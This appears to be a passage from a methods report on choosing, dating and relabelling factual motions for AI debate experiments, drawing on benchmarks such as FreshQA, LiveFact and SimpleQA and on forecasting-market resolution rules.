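### Filters for discussions of opinion

A filter designed for another kind of study can remove the motions a factual set needs. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 266 people, most of whom discussed controversial topics with a chatbot, to see whether the person or the chatbot changed position. The researchers chose 50 topics, excluding those they considered outdated, purely factual, one-sided or too technical.

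The researchers used "outdated" to mean tied to events that had concluded. Excluding such topics makes sense in a study of opinion, since people have little to say about a controversy that is over. Concluded events are better suited to factual motions because the answers are unlikely to change. The researchers also had no use for questions with an objectively correct answer, but a debate experiment needs them to measure judge accuracy.

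### What a third label solves

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) built a system that can answer "uncertain", as well as true or false, for claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and the system scores each argument. A fixed formula combines the scores into a strength between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, a strength of up to one third counts as false, at least two thirds as true, and anything in between as uncertain.

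One of their two test sets has 249 true, 251 false and 250 uncertain claims. The uncertain ones began as debate questions, which GPT-5 turned into statements where necessary. The researchers removed opinions by searching for words such as "should" and checking the results by hand. One claim they kept is "The use of robotics in manufacturing leads to better product quality."

The true and false claims came from a different collection, so a claim seems to have been labeled uncertain because of its origin, not because anyone had weighed the evidence. A model could do well on this set by recognizing the style of a debate topic. The best system scored 67.7% on it. On 1,746 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection in which all three labels come from the same fact-checking process, the best score was 48.5%, averaged over the three classes. Guessing would score about a third on either set. The gap is consistent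 with models using this shortcut, although the AVeriTeC claims may be harder.

Freedman and colleagues kept AVeriTeC claims with an ambiguous date and used GPT-5 to add the date from the collection's records, which produced claims such as "As of August 22, 2020, all government schools in India are being privatised." A motion writer can often do the same if the label is correct for that date.

A third label is useful when neither "true" nor "false" has good support, as was the case from 2008 to 2015 for the claim about keeping peanuts from infants. A labeller who had to choose between the two would have been guessing, and the experimenters would have scored judges against that guess.

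Labeling a motion "uncertain" does not make up for a missing date. "India is the world's most populous country" was false in 2015 and is true now, so the label would have been wrong then and would be wrong today. An "uncertain" label can also expire, as the one for peanuts would have when the trial results appeared in 2015, so it needs a date like any other label.

A third answer also complicates a two-sided debate. If the correct answer is "uncertain", both debaters defend a position the evidence does not support. Judges who guess among three answers are right a third of the time instead of half, so the results are hard to compare with those of earlier experiments. The simplest solution is to use "uncertain" during screening and leave motions with that answer out of the scored set.

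### A screening procedure

The following procedure combines these methods and also covers changes that the COVID-19 filter could miss:

1. **Mark the tense and any hidden dates.** Present-tense verbs refer to the time of the debate. So do words such as "current", "latest", "new" and "still", most superlatives, and descriptions such as "the prime minister", which can apply to different people at different times.
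2. **Name the possible cause of change.** It may be an event, a shift in a ranking, a revised statistic, new evidence or a new definition. Some motions have more than one.
3. **Estimate a yearly rate.** If the change has a known date, use the date instead. Otherwise start from the rate for similar motions, and raise it if the figure is close to the threshold.
4. **Search for a recent change.** Look for the newest good source for each answer and note when it appeared. If a language model does the search, tell it which change to look for, since models often fail to check facts that a request does not mention.
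5. **Have two people check the motion.** They should work separately and record the label, the cause and the rate before comparing notes. A disagreement often means that the wording is ambiguous.
6. **Keep, rewrite or drop the motion.** Rewriting usually means adding a date, a source or a definition.

The acceptable rate of answer changes depends on how long the team plans to use the set. If the team plans to use it for three years and can accept 2% of labels being outdated at the end, the average rate has to stay below about 0.7% a year. One motion with a rate of 20% a year would use up the allowance for about 30 motions.

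The table applies the procedure to eight motions, using the facts as they stood in November 2026.

| Motion | Hidden date or vague term | Possible cause of change | Rate or date | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are infinitely many prime numbers. | None | None expected | Near zero | Keep |
| Feeding peanut products to high-risk infants lowers their risk of peanut allergy. | None that matters | New evidence | At most 0.015 a year | Keep |
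| The United States is a party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. | "Is" | Event | 27 February 2027 | Rewrite |
| The world's most populous country has completed a census since 2015. | "Most populous", "has completed" | Ranking and event | 2027 | Rewrite |
| India's nominal GDP is larger than Japan's. | "Is" | Ranking and revision | About 0.5 a year | Rewrite |
| Pluto is a planet. | Whose definition? | New definition | About 0.01 a year | Rewrite |
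| US nonfarm payroll employment rose in June 2025. | Which release? | Revised statistic | February 2027 | Drop |
| Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread. | "Play", "stealth", "minor" | Event and new evidence | Cannot be estimated | Drop |

The rates are rough. Pluto's is one change in the 96 years since its discovery. The GDP figure is a guess based on the IMF's forecast that India will narrowly pass Japan in 2027. The peanut rate, 0.015, is the average for medical conclusions, but this conclusion is probably less likely than average to change because the randomized trial found a large difference.

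The census motion shows why the steps need to be separate. A checker who looks only at the tense might just add a date. Naming the cause of change raises the question of which country the motion is about, and the checker then finds by searching that India is due to finish its population count on 28 February 2027. The motion is false now but will probably become true soon after that date. It should name the country as well as the date.

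Specifying the data vintage in the payroll motion would keep its answer from changing, but the procedure still drops the motion because the estimated change in employment is so close to zero. A debate on it would test whether the judge can identify a particular release, not whether the judge can determine if employment rose.

### How many changeable motions get through?

Even a good filter misses some changeable motions. Suppose 120 of a team's 400 candidate motions have answers that may change. The team's filter catches 90% of these but also wrongly removes 15% of the 280 stable motions. These rates are invented because none of the studies above reports what share of changeable motions its filter catches.

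The filter removes 108 changeable motions and 42 stable ones. Of the 250 that remain, 12 are changeable, or 4.8%. If their answers change at a rate of 0.2 a year and never change back, five or six labels will be outdated after three years, about 2.2% of the set. Without the filter, 54 of the 400 labels would be outdated, or 13.5%. If the judge is equally accurate on all motions, a true gain of 10 points from debate would be measured as 9.6 points with the filter and 7.3 without it.

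The result depends heavily on how many of the candidates are changeable. If the team had taken its 400 motions from the news and 320 of them were changeable, the same filter would let through 32 changeable motions and 68 stable ones. Almost a third of the screened set could then go out of date, even though the filter still catches 90% of the changeable motions.

A second check helps most if it detects problems the filter misses. If it caught 90% of the 12 changeable motions that got past the filter, about one would remain, but if it caught only half, six would remain. If the filter and the people checking its results both look only for missing dates, they will both miss claims whose answers could change with new evidence.

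A team can measure its catch rate by hiding motions that are known to have changed among the candidates. MedChangeQA, the collection of medical questions whose answers have changed, is one source. The people and models doing the screening should not know which motions these are. Models may still have learned about the changes in training, which would make the filter look better than it is. The test also needs a fair number of these motions. If the filter catches 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%. For the team with 120 changeable candidates, that means about 4 to 26 would get through.

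## Choosing between time-invariant, dated and regularly relabelled motions

After screening candidate motions, a team has to decide what to do with those whose answers may change. It can drop them, give each one a reference date, or leave them in the present tense and recheck the labels on a schedule. It can also avoid the problem by holding debates about a text it supplies. These policies differ in what the judge already knows and how much the debaters have to argue about, so debates run under them do not all measure the same thing.

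### Time-invariant motions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. Every question had to have an answer that would not change. Writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season might change the answer, but they could ask about season 13. The researchers also banned questions that merely added "as of 2023", which they thought would make the set contrived.

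ChatGPT flagged questions that seemed to break the rule, and the writers revised them. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and said whether the answer would stay the same. The researchers dropped a question if the two answers differed or if the second person thought the answer might change.

This procedure does not guarantee correct labels. When a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, the researchers found real faults in 2.8% of them. The most common were ambiguous wording, disagreement between reputable sources, and questions with more than one right answer, none of which is related to time.

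In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions. At several stages they favoured questions that leading models got wrong. They then compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145 (11.9%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. Choosing hard questions probably raised that share, because a model's correct answer to a mislabelled question is marked wrong.

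The same can happen with motions. Suppose 5% of a team's labels are outdated and its judge is right 70% of the time on every motion. If the team keeps only the motions on which the judge disagrees with the label, about 11% of the remaining labels are outdated.

A larger drawback of time-invariant motions is that the judge may not need a debate to decide them. Most judges already know, for example, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Stable facts can also be obscure, as SimpleQA shows. GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of its questions correctly, and the best model that Haas and colleagues tested answered 55.3% of the questions in their verified set. But obscure facts seldom leave much to argue about. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and one question asks whom a British linguist married in 1985. With search tools, models scored almost perfectly on the verified set, so in a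 debate between models that can search, the judge would mostly just have to read a quotation.

A judge model may also be harder to persuade on stable facts. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested language models that graded answers against a supplied reference answer. When the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong one, the models resisted it more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. The researchers suggest that models hold stronger beliefs about stable facts. They did not test debates, but a judge with strong beliefs could well ignore both debaters.

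The best time-invariant motions are about closed questions that still take some reasoning to answer. One example is the motion about supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, from the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Researchers can use such motions to measure whether debate helps a judge weigh evidence, and can repeat the measurement years later with the same labels.

### Dated motions

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a looser rule than SimpleQA for questions that models should answer from memory. Either the fact must be static, such as the capital of France, or the question must include a date, as in "Who was president of the United States in 1995?" The rule allows tacked-on dates such as "as of 2023", which SimpleQA banned. That ban was a matter of style, because a tacked-on date fixes the answer just as well as a more natural phrase does.

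The drawback of debating a dated motion is that it may test memory for dates. For example, the motion could be "The United States was a party to the Paris Agreement on 1 January 2026." Anyone who knows that the withdrawal took effect on 27 January can answer it, and the debaters can add little else. A wrong verdict may show only that the judge mixed up two periods, as the models tested by Zhu and colleagues often did when given accurate text about the wrong year.

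Some dated motions require more argument, such as "The weaker rupee accounts for more than half of the fall in the IMF's figure for India's 2025 GDP between its April 2025 and April 2026 releases." Both releases are fixed, so no later event can change the answer. Debaters would have to separate the effect of the exchange rate from that of India's revised national accounts. Labelling the motion would also take an economist some work, whereas anyone can look up the date of a withdrawal.

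### Undated motions with refreshed labels

#### FreshQA

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, built a set of 600 questions called FreshQA that they intended to keep updating. They reserved 500 for testing, divided equally among four categories:

| Category | How often the answer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping |
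| Slow-changing | Typically over several years | How many vehicle models Tesla offers |
| Fast-changing | Typically within a year | Which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German prize |
| False premise | When the premise becomes true | In which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play |

The question writers noted the year each answer last changed, and the researchers added the date of the next expected review. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. A question's category can also change. In 2023, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise, but it would become fast-changing if he remarried. Because answers may change, Vu and colleagues advise testing on the latest version of the question set as soon as possible after its release.

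The original tests all took place on 26 April 2023. Without search, GPT-4 never scored above 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent knowledge. Some correct answers were probably luck. The series *Succession* had won the latest Emmy for best drama, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer from old data. Adding Google results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on the whole set by 32.6 percentage points, or by 49.0 points under stricter marking that gave no credit for an answer with any false detail.

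Those models are now old, but FreshQA is still in use. The FreshLLMs team says on its GitHub page that it updates the set "weekly or upon request", and keeps the older versions with their dates. A later copy of the page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 54 versions from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025. A strict weekly schedule would have produced 63, and the longest gap between versions was 47 days. *Search From the Start* (2026) tested its models on a version dated 21 April 2026, so updates continued into that year.

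#### LiveFact

A team can also write new claims each month instead of relabelling old ones. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for fake-news detection. Its first edition covers 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025.

For each event, the researchers collected search results and sorted them by date into three sets of evidence. The first set ends three days before the event's headline, the second on the day of the headline and the third three days after it. Together they contain 25,064 items, or about 34 per event. To respect copyright, the researchers kept only page titles, source names and publication times, so a model is given much less text than a debater who can quote whole passages.

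OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims, split about equally between real, fake and ambiguous. An ambiguous claim adds something that nobody can verify, such as a politician's private motive. Each claim has one label for its final status and another for what a person could conclude from the evidence available by the cutoff. A true claim can thus count as ambiguous before the event and real afterwards.

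| Evidence ends | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| On the day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Xu and colleagues tested 22 models, 18 of them in the main comparison. Under the paper's definition, a model receives the same input whichever label the researchers use. The second and third columns below therefore show how much a score can depend on the date a label refers to.

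| Model | Three days before, final label | Three days before, evidence-based label | Three days after, final label | Average of all 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3% | 66.7% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8% | 62.2% | 81.8% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9% | 68.4% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2% | 82.8% | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.9% | 23.7% | 69.8% | 55.9% |

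GPT-5.2 gains 33 points when the label reflects the available evidence, because it often answers "ambiguous" when that evidence is insufficient. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct loses 21 points because it usually answers "real" or "fake". The four highest averages are within a point of each other, too close to rank the models. Most of the models without instruction tuning scored far lower because they did not follow the required answer format.

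Accuracy can mislead when one label dominates. A judge that always answered "ambiguous" would score 84.2% on the earliest evidence, more than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. The researchers therefore also report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels. Always answering "ambiguous" would give a macro F1 of about 30%, while GPT-5.2, the best model, got 64.2%.

The line between "fake" and "ambiguous" is also less clear than the labels suggest. Fake claims were supposed to contain fabricated details that the evidence did not support. In one published example, three astronauts stranded in orbit have used over 65% of their emergency oxygen, according to a leaked bulletin. A reader with only the news reports could reasonably call this claim unverifiable.

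New claims protect against memorization. LiveFact simulated a leak by training three models on a mixture that included its own claims and final labels. Qwen3-30B, one of the three, went from 77.0% to 99.9% accuracy on the latest evidence. Replacing the names in the claims with fictional ones lowered its accuracy to 84.8%. A team that publishes its motions and labels therefore risks losing them as a test for later models.

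Checking claims limits the size of each edition. The researchers reviewed every claim at least three times and identify this as the bottleneck. If each review took two minutes, reviewing one month's claims would take about 440 hours.

#### Comparing scores from different months

Regular relabelling keeps each score correct for its own month, but scores from different months still aren't directly comparable. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of motions whose answers have stayed the same for a year and on 60% of the others. If 10% of the motions changed in the year before January, the judge scores 78% that month. If 30% changed in the year before July, it scores 74% because the set has become harder, even though the judge is no worse.

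Scores can also change when a team or a developer changes the search tool. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), each of the five models scored highest on FreshQA with its own developer's search tool.

A team can make results from different months easier to compare by rerunning an older model on each new version and by keeping a fixed group of unchanged motions. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores the answers from before the reform and includes places the reform did not change. In a debate set, a judge who does badly only on changed motions probably relies on old information, while one who does badly on both kinds is weak overall.

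### Motions about a supplied text

When a debate is about a supplied text, nothing that happens later can change the answer. Michael and colleagues took their questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY collection. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. Each debate set the correct answer against the most tempting wrong option.

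The judges had no useful memories of the stories. In 91% of the debates, they put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% before the arguments began. Their later accuracy of 84% therefore came almost entirely from the debate. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges could not have just read it themselves. Few motions about the real world let researchers separate the effect of a debate so cleanly from what the judges already knew.

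The labels can still be wrong. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the recorded answer was correct, and from these ratings the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Bad questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, or about three verdicts. Because the judge had to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, a debate about an ambiguous question could turn into an argument about what the writer meant.

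A story also lacks much of what makes real disputes hard. The judge has no prior opinion to overcome, and the debaters never have to explain why two respectable sources disagree or why an old report no longer applies. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions and with judges who hold strong views.

The policy also needs care when the judge is a model, because a judge that remembers the story may not need the debate. The stories are in the public domain, and GPT-4 had probably seen them in training, but this hardly mattered when GPT-4 was a debater because it had the text anyway. A team with a model as judge should use unpublished texts. It could also supply a folder of dated news reports and ask what they support, as LiveFact does. This reintroduces conflicting sources while keeping the label fixed.

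### Should a set include live disputes?

People will most need help from debate on questions that nobody has settled. An experiment that uses only settled motions may overstate how well debate works on those questions. On a settled motion, the honest debater can often cite a textbook or an expert consensus, and a judge who learns to follow the consensus will score well, but unsettled questions have no consensus to follow. Motions whose answers can change also include many recent facts, which a judge is less likely to have memorized.

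A judge's measured accuracy means little if the labels are uncertain. Suppose a judge scores 74% and anywhere from zero to 20% of the labels are wrong. If the judge is equally accurate on all motions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 90%. The problem is worse for live disputes. If a team labels each motion with the majority view of experts and that view turns out to be right 70% of the time, a true gain of 10 points from debate will be measured as 4 points, and the team will need about six times as many motions to detect it as it would with correct labels.

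The objection is sound, but it is not a reason to avoid recent facts, because a motion can be about a recent event and still have a fixed answer. For example, "The computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026" is about an event that a model trained in 2025 cannot know of, and its answer will stay the same. A team that wants to avoid memorized answers can write dated motions about the past few months and replace them when newer models have learned the answers.

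The team can hold debates on live disputes now and score the judges' verdicts once the answer is known. In 2010, for example, it could have recorded verdicts on whether keeping peanuts from high-risk infants prevents allergies, then scored them when the trial results appeared in 2015. This takes years, and it works only for disputes that somebody eventually settles. In the meantime, the team can measure whether judges who read the same debate agree, although they can agree and all be wrong. Live disputes are worth including, as long as they don't count towards judge accuracy until they have a reliable label.

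### Which policy suits which purpose

| Purpose | Motions to use | Reason | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing debate protocols in one month | Supplied texts, or undated motions with freshly checked labels | Every protocol faces the same labels, and few expire in a month | Recheck the labels if one protocol runs late |
| Tracking models over years | Time-invariant and dated motions | The labels stay the same from one model to the next | Keep the labels unpublished |
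| Testing debaters who search | Undated motions, about half with recently changed answers | A changed answer shows whether a debater looked for news | Use one search tool and one run date for all |
| Training judges or debaters | Time-invariant motions and supplied texts, with some dated motions | An outdated label would reward the old answer | Remove any motion whose label is in doubt |

Even a fairly high rate of change does little harm to comparisons made within a month, because at 0.1 changes per motion a year, fewer than 1% of the labels expire. The choice then depends on whether the team wants a judge with no earlier knowledge, as with the stories, or one who has opinions about the world.

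The test of debaters who search also needs motions whose answers have not changed. If every answer had recently changed, a judge could score perfectly by always siding with the debater who said the answer had changed.

### The yearly cost for 200 motions

Suppose a team runs debates throughout the year on 200 undated motions about politics, economics and medicine. It sorts the motions into three groups by how often their answers change, perhaps using the evergreen classifier by Pletenev and colleagues as a first pass. Forty have answers that change at a rate of 0.5 a year, 80 at 0.1 and 80 at 0.01.

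Two people check each label separately for ten minutes each, so one check takes 20 minutes of work. When an answer has changed, they spend another hour and a half in total agreeing on the new label and recording the sources. The estimates below assume that the checkers catch every change and that no answer changes back between checks.

| Schedule | Checks per year | Hours per year | Average share of labels outdated |
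|---|---|---|---|
| All motions monthly | 2,400 | 840 | 0.6% |
| All motions quarterly | 800 | 310 | 1.7% |
| All motions yearly | 200 | 100 | 6.4% |
| Fast group monthly, middle group twice a year, slow group yearly | 720 | 280 | 1.6% |

Checking each of the three groups of motions at its own interval gives slightly better labels than checking every motion quarterly, and takes less work. Setting a review date for each question, as in FreshQA, has the same advantage. At 20 minutes per question, checking all 600 FreshQA questions weekly would take 10,400 hours a year.

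If the team runs debates only twice a year, it should check all the labels just before each run rather than on a fixed schedule. This takes about 170 hours and leaves almost no outdated labels when the debates take place.

The choice also depends on what the team wants to learn. If it wants to track models over several years, it should add dates to the 120 motions in the fast and middle groups. Rewriting them is a one-time task that takes 120 hours, at an hour each. After that, checking all 200 motions each year for revised statistics and new evidence takes about 67 hours, plus time for any corrections.

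If the team also wants to know whether debaters notice when answers have changed, it should keep the 40 fast-changing motions undated and report their results separately. Monthly checks and relabelling for those 40 alone take about 190 hours a year, or nearly five weeks of full-time work.

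## Wording a dated motion and recording its label

A date alone may not settle a motion. Whether "On 1 July 2023 India had more inhabitants than China" is true depends on whether China includes Hong Kong. The 2022 edition of the UN's population estimates puts India about three million people ahead on that date, but the UN counts Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan separately. Hong Kong alone has about 7.5 million people, so including it makes the motion false. Naming the UN as the source helps, because the UN's usage then applies, but "mainland China" is clearer.

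### What a dated motion should specify

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Reference date or period | The answer depends on when the debate takes place. |
| Place | A country and its states or territories may have different answers. |
| Quantity and unit | India's economy is smaller than Japan's at market exchange rates but much larger after adjusting for local prices. |
| Threshold | Two labellers can disagree about whether 3% inflation is "high". |
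| Source | Two good sources can give different figures for the same day. |
| Data vintage | A later release can change the figure. |
| Rule for ties | "At least 500,000" and "more than 500,000" give opposite labels for exactly 500,000. |
| Rule for a missing source | Nobody can check the label if the agency takes the data offline. |

Few motions need all eight. A motion about a statistic usually needs most of them, while "The computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026" needs only its date.

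Even when a motion's date is clear, its ordinary words can be ambiguous. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

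*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, recommends the clairvoyance test. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future and asks whether that person could answer it definitively. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because countries often fight without declaring war. A writer can test a factual motion in the same way by imagining a reader who knows every fact but cannot ask the writer what a word means.

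A motion with all these details can be too long to debate comfortably. The same guidelines advise moving the finer details out of the headline, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds that the headline should not make a stronger or weaker claim than the detailed rules. A debate team can likewise keep the motion short and put the details in a note underneath. Both debaters and the judge should see the note, or the judge may answer a different question from the one the team scores.

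### How forecasters deal with revised figures

Forecasters write questions before the answers exist, so they have to decide in advance which figure will count. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, ties each contract to a source and a time. Kalshi's *PAYROLLS* covers the monthly change in US employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its report at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, and Kalshi uses the figure that the Bureau shows when the contract expires at 10:00 a.m. Later revisions do not count. A contract on a gain in June 2025 would therefore have paid out on the first figure, even though revisions later turned the gain into a loss.

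The rules also explicitly cover ties. A contract on "above 100,000" pays only if the figure is strictly above 100,000, and one on "below 100,000" pays only if it is strictly below, so neither pays if the figure is exactly 100,000. "Between" includes both ends of the range.

The 2026 terms in Kalshi's *POLITICALECONOMICEVENTS* contain the same clause on revisions. For sports, Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME* ranks the acceptable sources, starting with the competition's governing body, so the higher-ranked source settles any disagreement between two of them. Kalshi's terms for comparing assets also fix the unit and the number of decimal places. Rounding can change the answer when two figures are close. The IMF's April 2025 forecast put India's GDP only $0.59 billion above Japan's, and both round to $4.19 trillion, so "India's GDP was larger" is true before rounding but false afterward.

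Kalshi's rule for missing payroll data would be a bad model for debates. If the Bureau has not released a month's data when the payroll contract expires, the contract uses the last available month. Traders need a payout, but a motion about June should not be labeled using May's data. Kalshi amended its general rules in 2024 so that it can divide the money fairly when missing data leave a result undetermined. A debate team can leave such a motion out of the score.

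By contrast, Metaculus assumes by default that a question is about the true answer and that the named source is only a good approximation. If the source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, the administrators try to replace it with an equivalent. An author can prevent this by stating that the question tracks one source regardless of what others publish.

Metaculus may change a result if the original decision was wrong given the information available at the time. By this standard, a later revision alone would not reopen a question decided by a correct reading of the first release. Authors can also ask for a second decision, for example when an election's final count contradicts the early results. Metaculus calls a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question is faulty, and it scores neither. Both categories would be useful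 for motions.

Kalshi's approach suits motions about statistics, because a named release settles the answer. Metaculus's default suits scientific claims. A team that wants to know whether debate leads judges to the truth about a treatment should not score the judges on what one panel concluded in 2008. The label for such a claim must change with the evidence, so the team needs to review it regularly.

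### Auditing the statements in Carro's study

These problems arise in the motion set that Carro and colleagues built for their experiments on people's and models' beliefs. The set contains 100 items, ten for each of ten technologies or discoveries. Each item pairs a correct statement with an incorrect one, and each statement belongs to a broader belief about the topic. For example, the false statement that Frontier was the first petascale computer belongs to the false belief that nobody has built an exascale computer. An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, a thousand times as many as a petascale one.

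Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers ran every debate twice, swapping the order of the sides, which gave 200 debates. Across five experiments, 507 people served as judges, and about half of them started with the false broader belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, matching 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

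Debate had mixed effects on model judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved after debate, but Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though this drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and the stronger models probably already knew many of the facts.

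The researchers took the true statements from specialist sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones to match them in length and detail. No domain experts checked the statements. The appendix gives one example for each topic:

| Statement labelled true (shortened) | Weak point | Can the label expire? |
|---|---|---|
| The US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market | The ban covered flights over land | No |
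| The US Army and the University of Hawai'i are working on bioprinting for injured soldiers | "Are working" | Yes, when the project ends |
| The Joint European Torus achieved a record-breaking 59 megajoules of fusion energy | No date; the same machine reached 69 megajoules in 2023 | Only if "record" means the current record |
| McKinsey estimates that there will be 2,000 to 5,000 quantum computers by 2030 | No publication date for the estimate | Yes, with a new estimate |
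| In 2021, the Inspiration4 space mission provided data on physiological changes | The date fits the flight, but the main results came out in 2024 | No |
| Mirror organisms are still decades away, but experts are already concerned | A forecast with no date | Yes |
| Jacob Hanna specializes in synthetic embryo models | "Specializes" | Yes, if he changes field |
| In 2022, Frontier became the world's first public exascale computer | "Public" has two meanings | No |
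| In 2020, the pandemic prevented a new image of the M87 black hole | None | No |
| In 2023, NASA researchers confirmed the Webb telescope's first exoplanet | None | No |

The correct answers to four of the ten statements can become outdated because the statements are in the present tense. The examples are not a random sample, so this proportion cannot be generalized to the whole set.

The Frontier statement stays true because it describes a completed event. In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first computer on the TOP500 ranking to pass 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Faster machines have appeared since, but Frontier is still the first. The word "public" matters because China reportedly had machines this fast a year earlier, but their operators never submitted them to the ranking. If those reports are correct, "first exascale computer" would be false.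 Since "public" could also mean publicly owned, "the first exascale computer on the TOP500 list" would be better.

"Still decades away" predicts when somebody will create a fully mirrored organism, so nobody can confirm it for decades. If a laboratory succeeded in 2038, the statement would have been false when Carro and colleagues used it. It is also a stronger claim than the one a group of scientists made in *Science* in December 2024, that mirror life was probably at least a decade away. The prediction is unnecessary because the item is about whether experts are worried. "By the end of 2024, scientists had publicly warned that mirror bacteria could cause serious ecological harm" keeps that question and has a fixed answer.

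#### False claims that were once true

The broader false belief in the Frontier item is that scientists have not yet developed exascale computing. According to the TOP500 list, this was true until May 2022. The specific false statement about Frontier was never true, because IBM's Roadrunner became the first petascale computer in 2008. But Carro and colleagues required debaters to argue in line with the broader belief, so the debater on the false side defends a position that was correct for decades and can recall many real articles that describe exascale computing as a future goal.

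A judge whose knowledge ends in 2021 would have good reason to believe that debater. The effect was probably small for the study's model judges, because even the older ones, such as GPT-4o, have stated cutoffs after Frontier's debut, but some human judges may have last read about supercomputers many years ago. The false side of the Webb item was also partly true until January 2023, when the telescope was first used to confirm an exoplanet.

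Motions whose correct answers have changed are worth keeping, since people often have to correct beliefs that used to be right. However, a judge may reach a wrong verdict on one of these motions because its knowledge is out of date, so the error is weaker evidence that lies are persuasive. A team should record when the false side was last true and report results on these motions separately.

The faulty examples are unlikely to overturn the main result for human judges. Each judge saw one debate, and with 92 judges and 100 items, one wrong label would change the measured accuracy by about one percentage point. If a tenth of the labels were wrong and judges were equally accurate on all items, the actual gain would be 20.4 points instead of the measured 16.3.

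### Five motions rewritten

The motions below each have a different cause of change.

| Cause of change | Original | Dated motion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The United States is a party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. | On 1 July 2026 the United States was a party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, according to the UN's treaty records. | True |
| Ranking | India's nominal GDP is larger than Japan's. | For 2025, India's nominal GDP in US dollars at market exchange rates was larger than Japan's, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026. | False |
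| Revised statistic | US employers added more than half a million jobs in 2025. | In 2025, US nonfarm payroll employment rose by more than one million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release of 11 February 2026. | False |
| New evidence | Feeding peanut products to high-risk infants lowers their risk of peanut allergy. | In the 2015 trial by Du Toit and colleagues, infants assigned to eat peanut products had a lower rate of peanut allergy at age five than infants assigned to avoid them. | True |
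| New definition | Pluto is a planet. | Under the definition that the International Astronomical Union adopted on 24 August 2006, Pluto is a planet of the solar system. | False |

The treaty motion uses "was" and "on 1 July 2026" because the same claim in the present tense will become false in February 2027. The date falls after the US gave notice of withdrawal but before the withdrawal takes effect, so the debater on the false side has a real document to cite. "According to the UN's treaty records" names the authority that determines who is a party.

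In the GDP motion, "for 2025" identifies the year measured and "April 2026" identifies the release. The motion needs both dates because the same release also forecasts later years. "In US dollars at market exchange rates" excludes the comparison adjusted for local prices, in which India's GDP would be larger. If the two figures are equal, the motion is false because it says "larger". Because the motion names the IMF, it follows the IMF's practice of using India's fiscal year.

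"Nonfarm payroll employment" replaces "jobs" because the Bureau also runs a household survey that counts farm workers and the self-employed. The release date specifies which version of the estimates to use. The new threshold of one million matters more than either change, because the February 2026 revision moved the estimate across half a million, while the old and revised estimates are both well below one million. Naming the release is now only a precaution, and debaters can argue about the labour market instead of publication dates.

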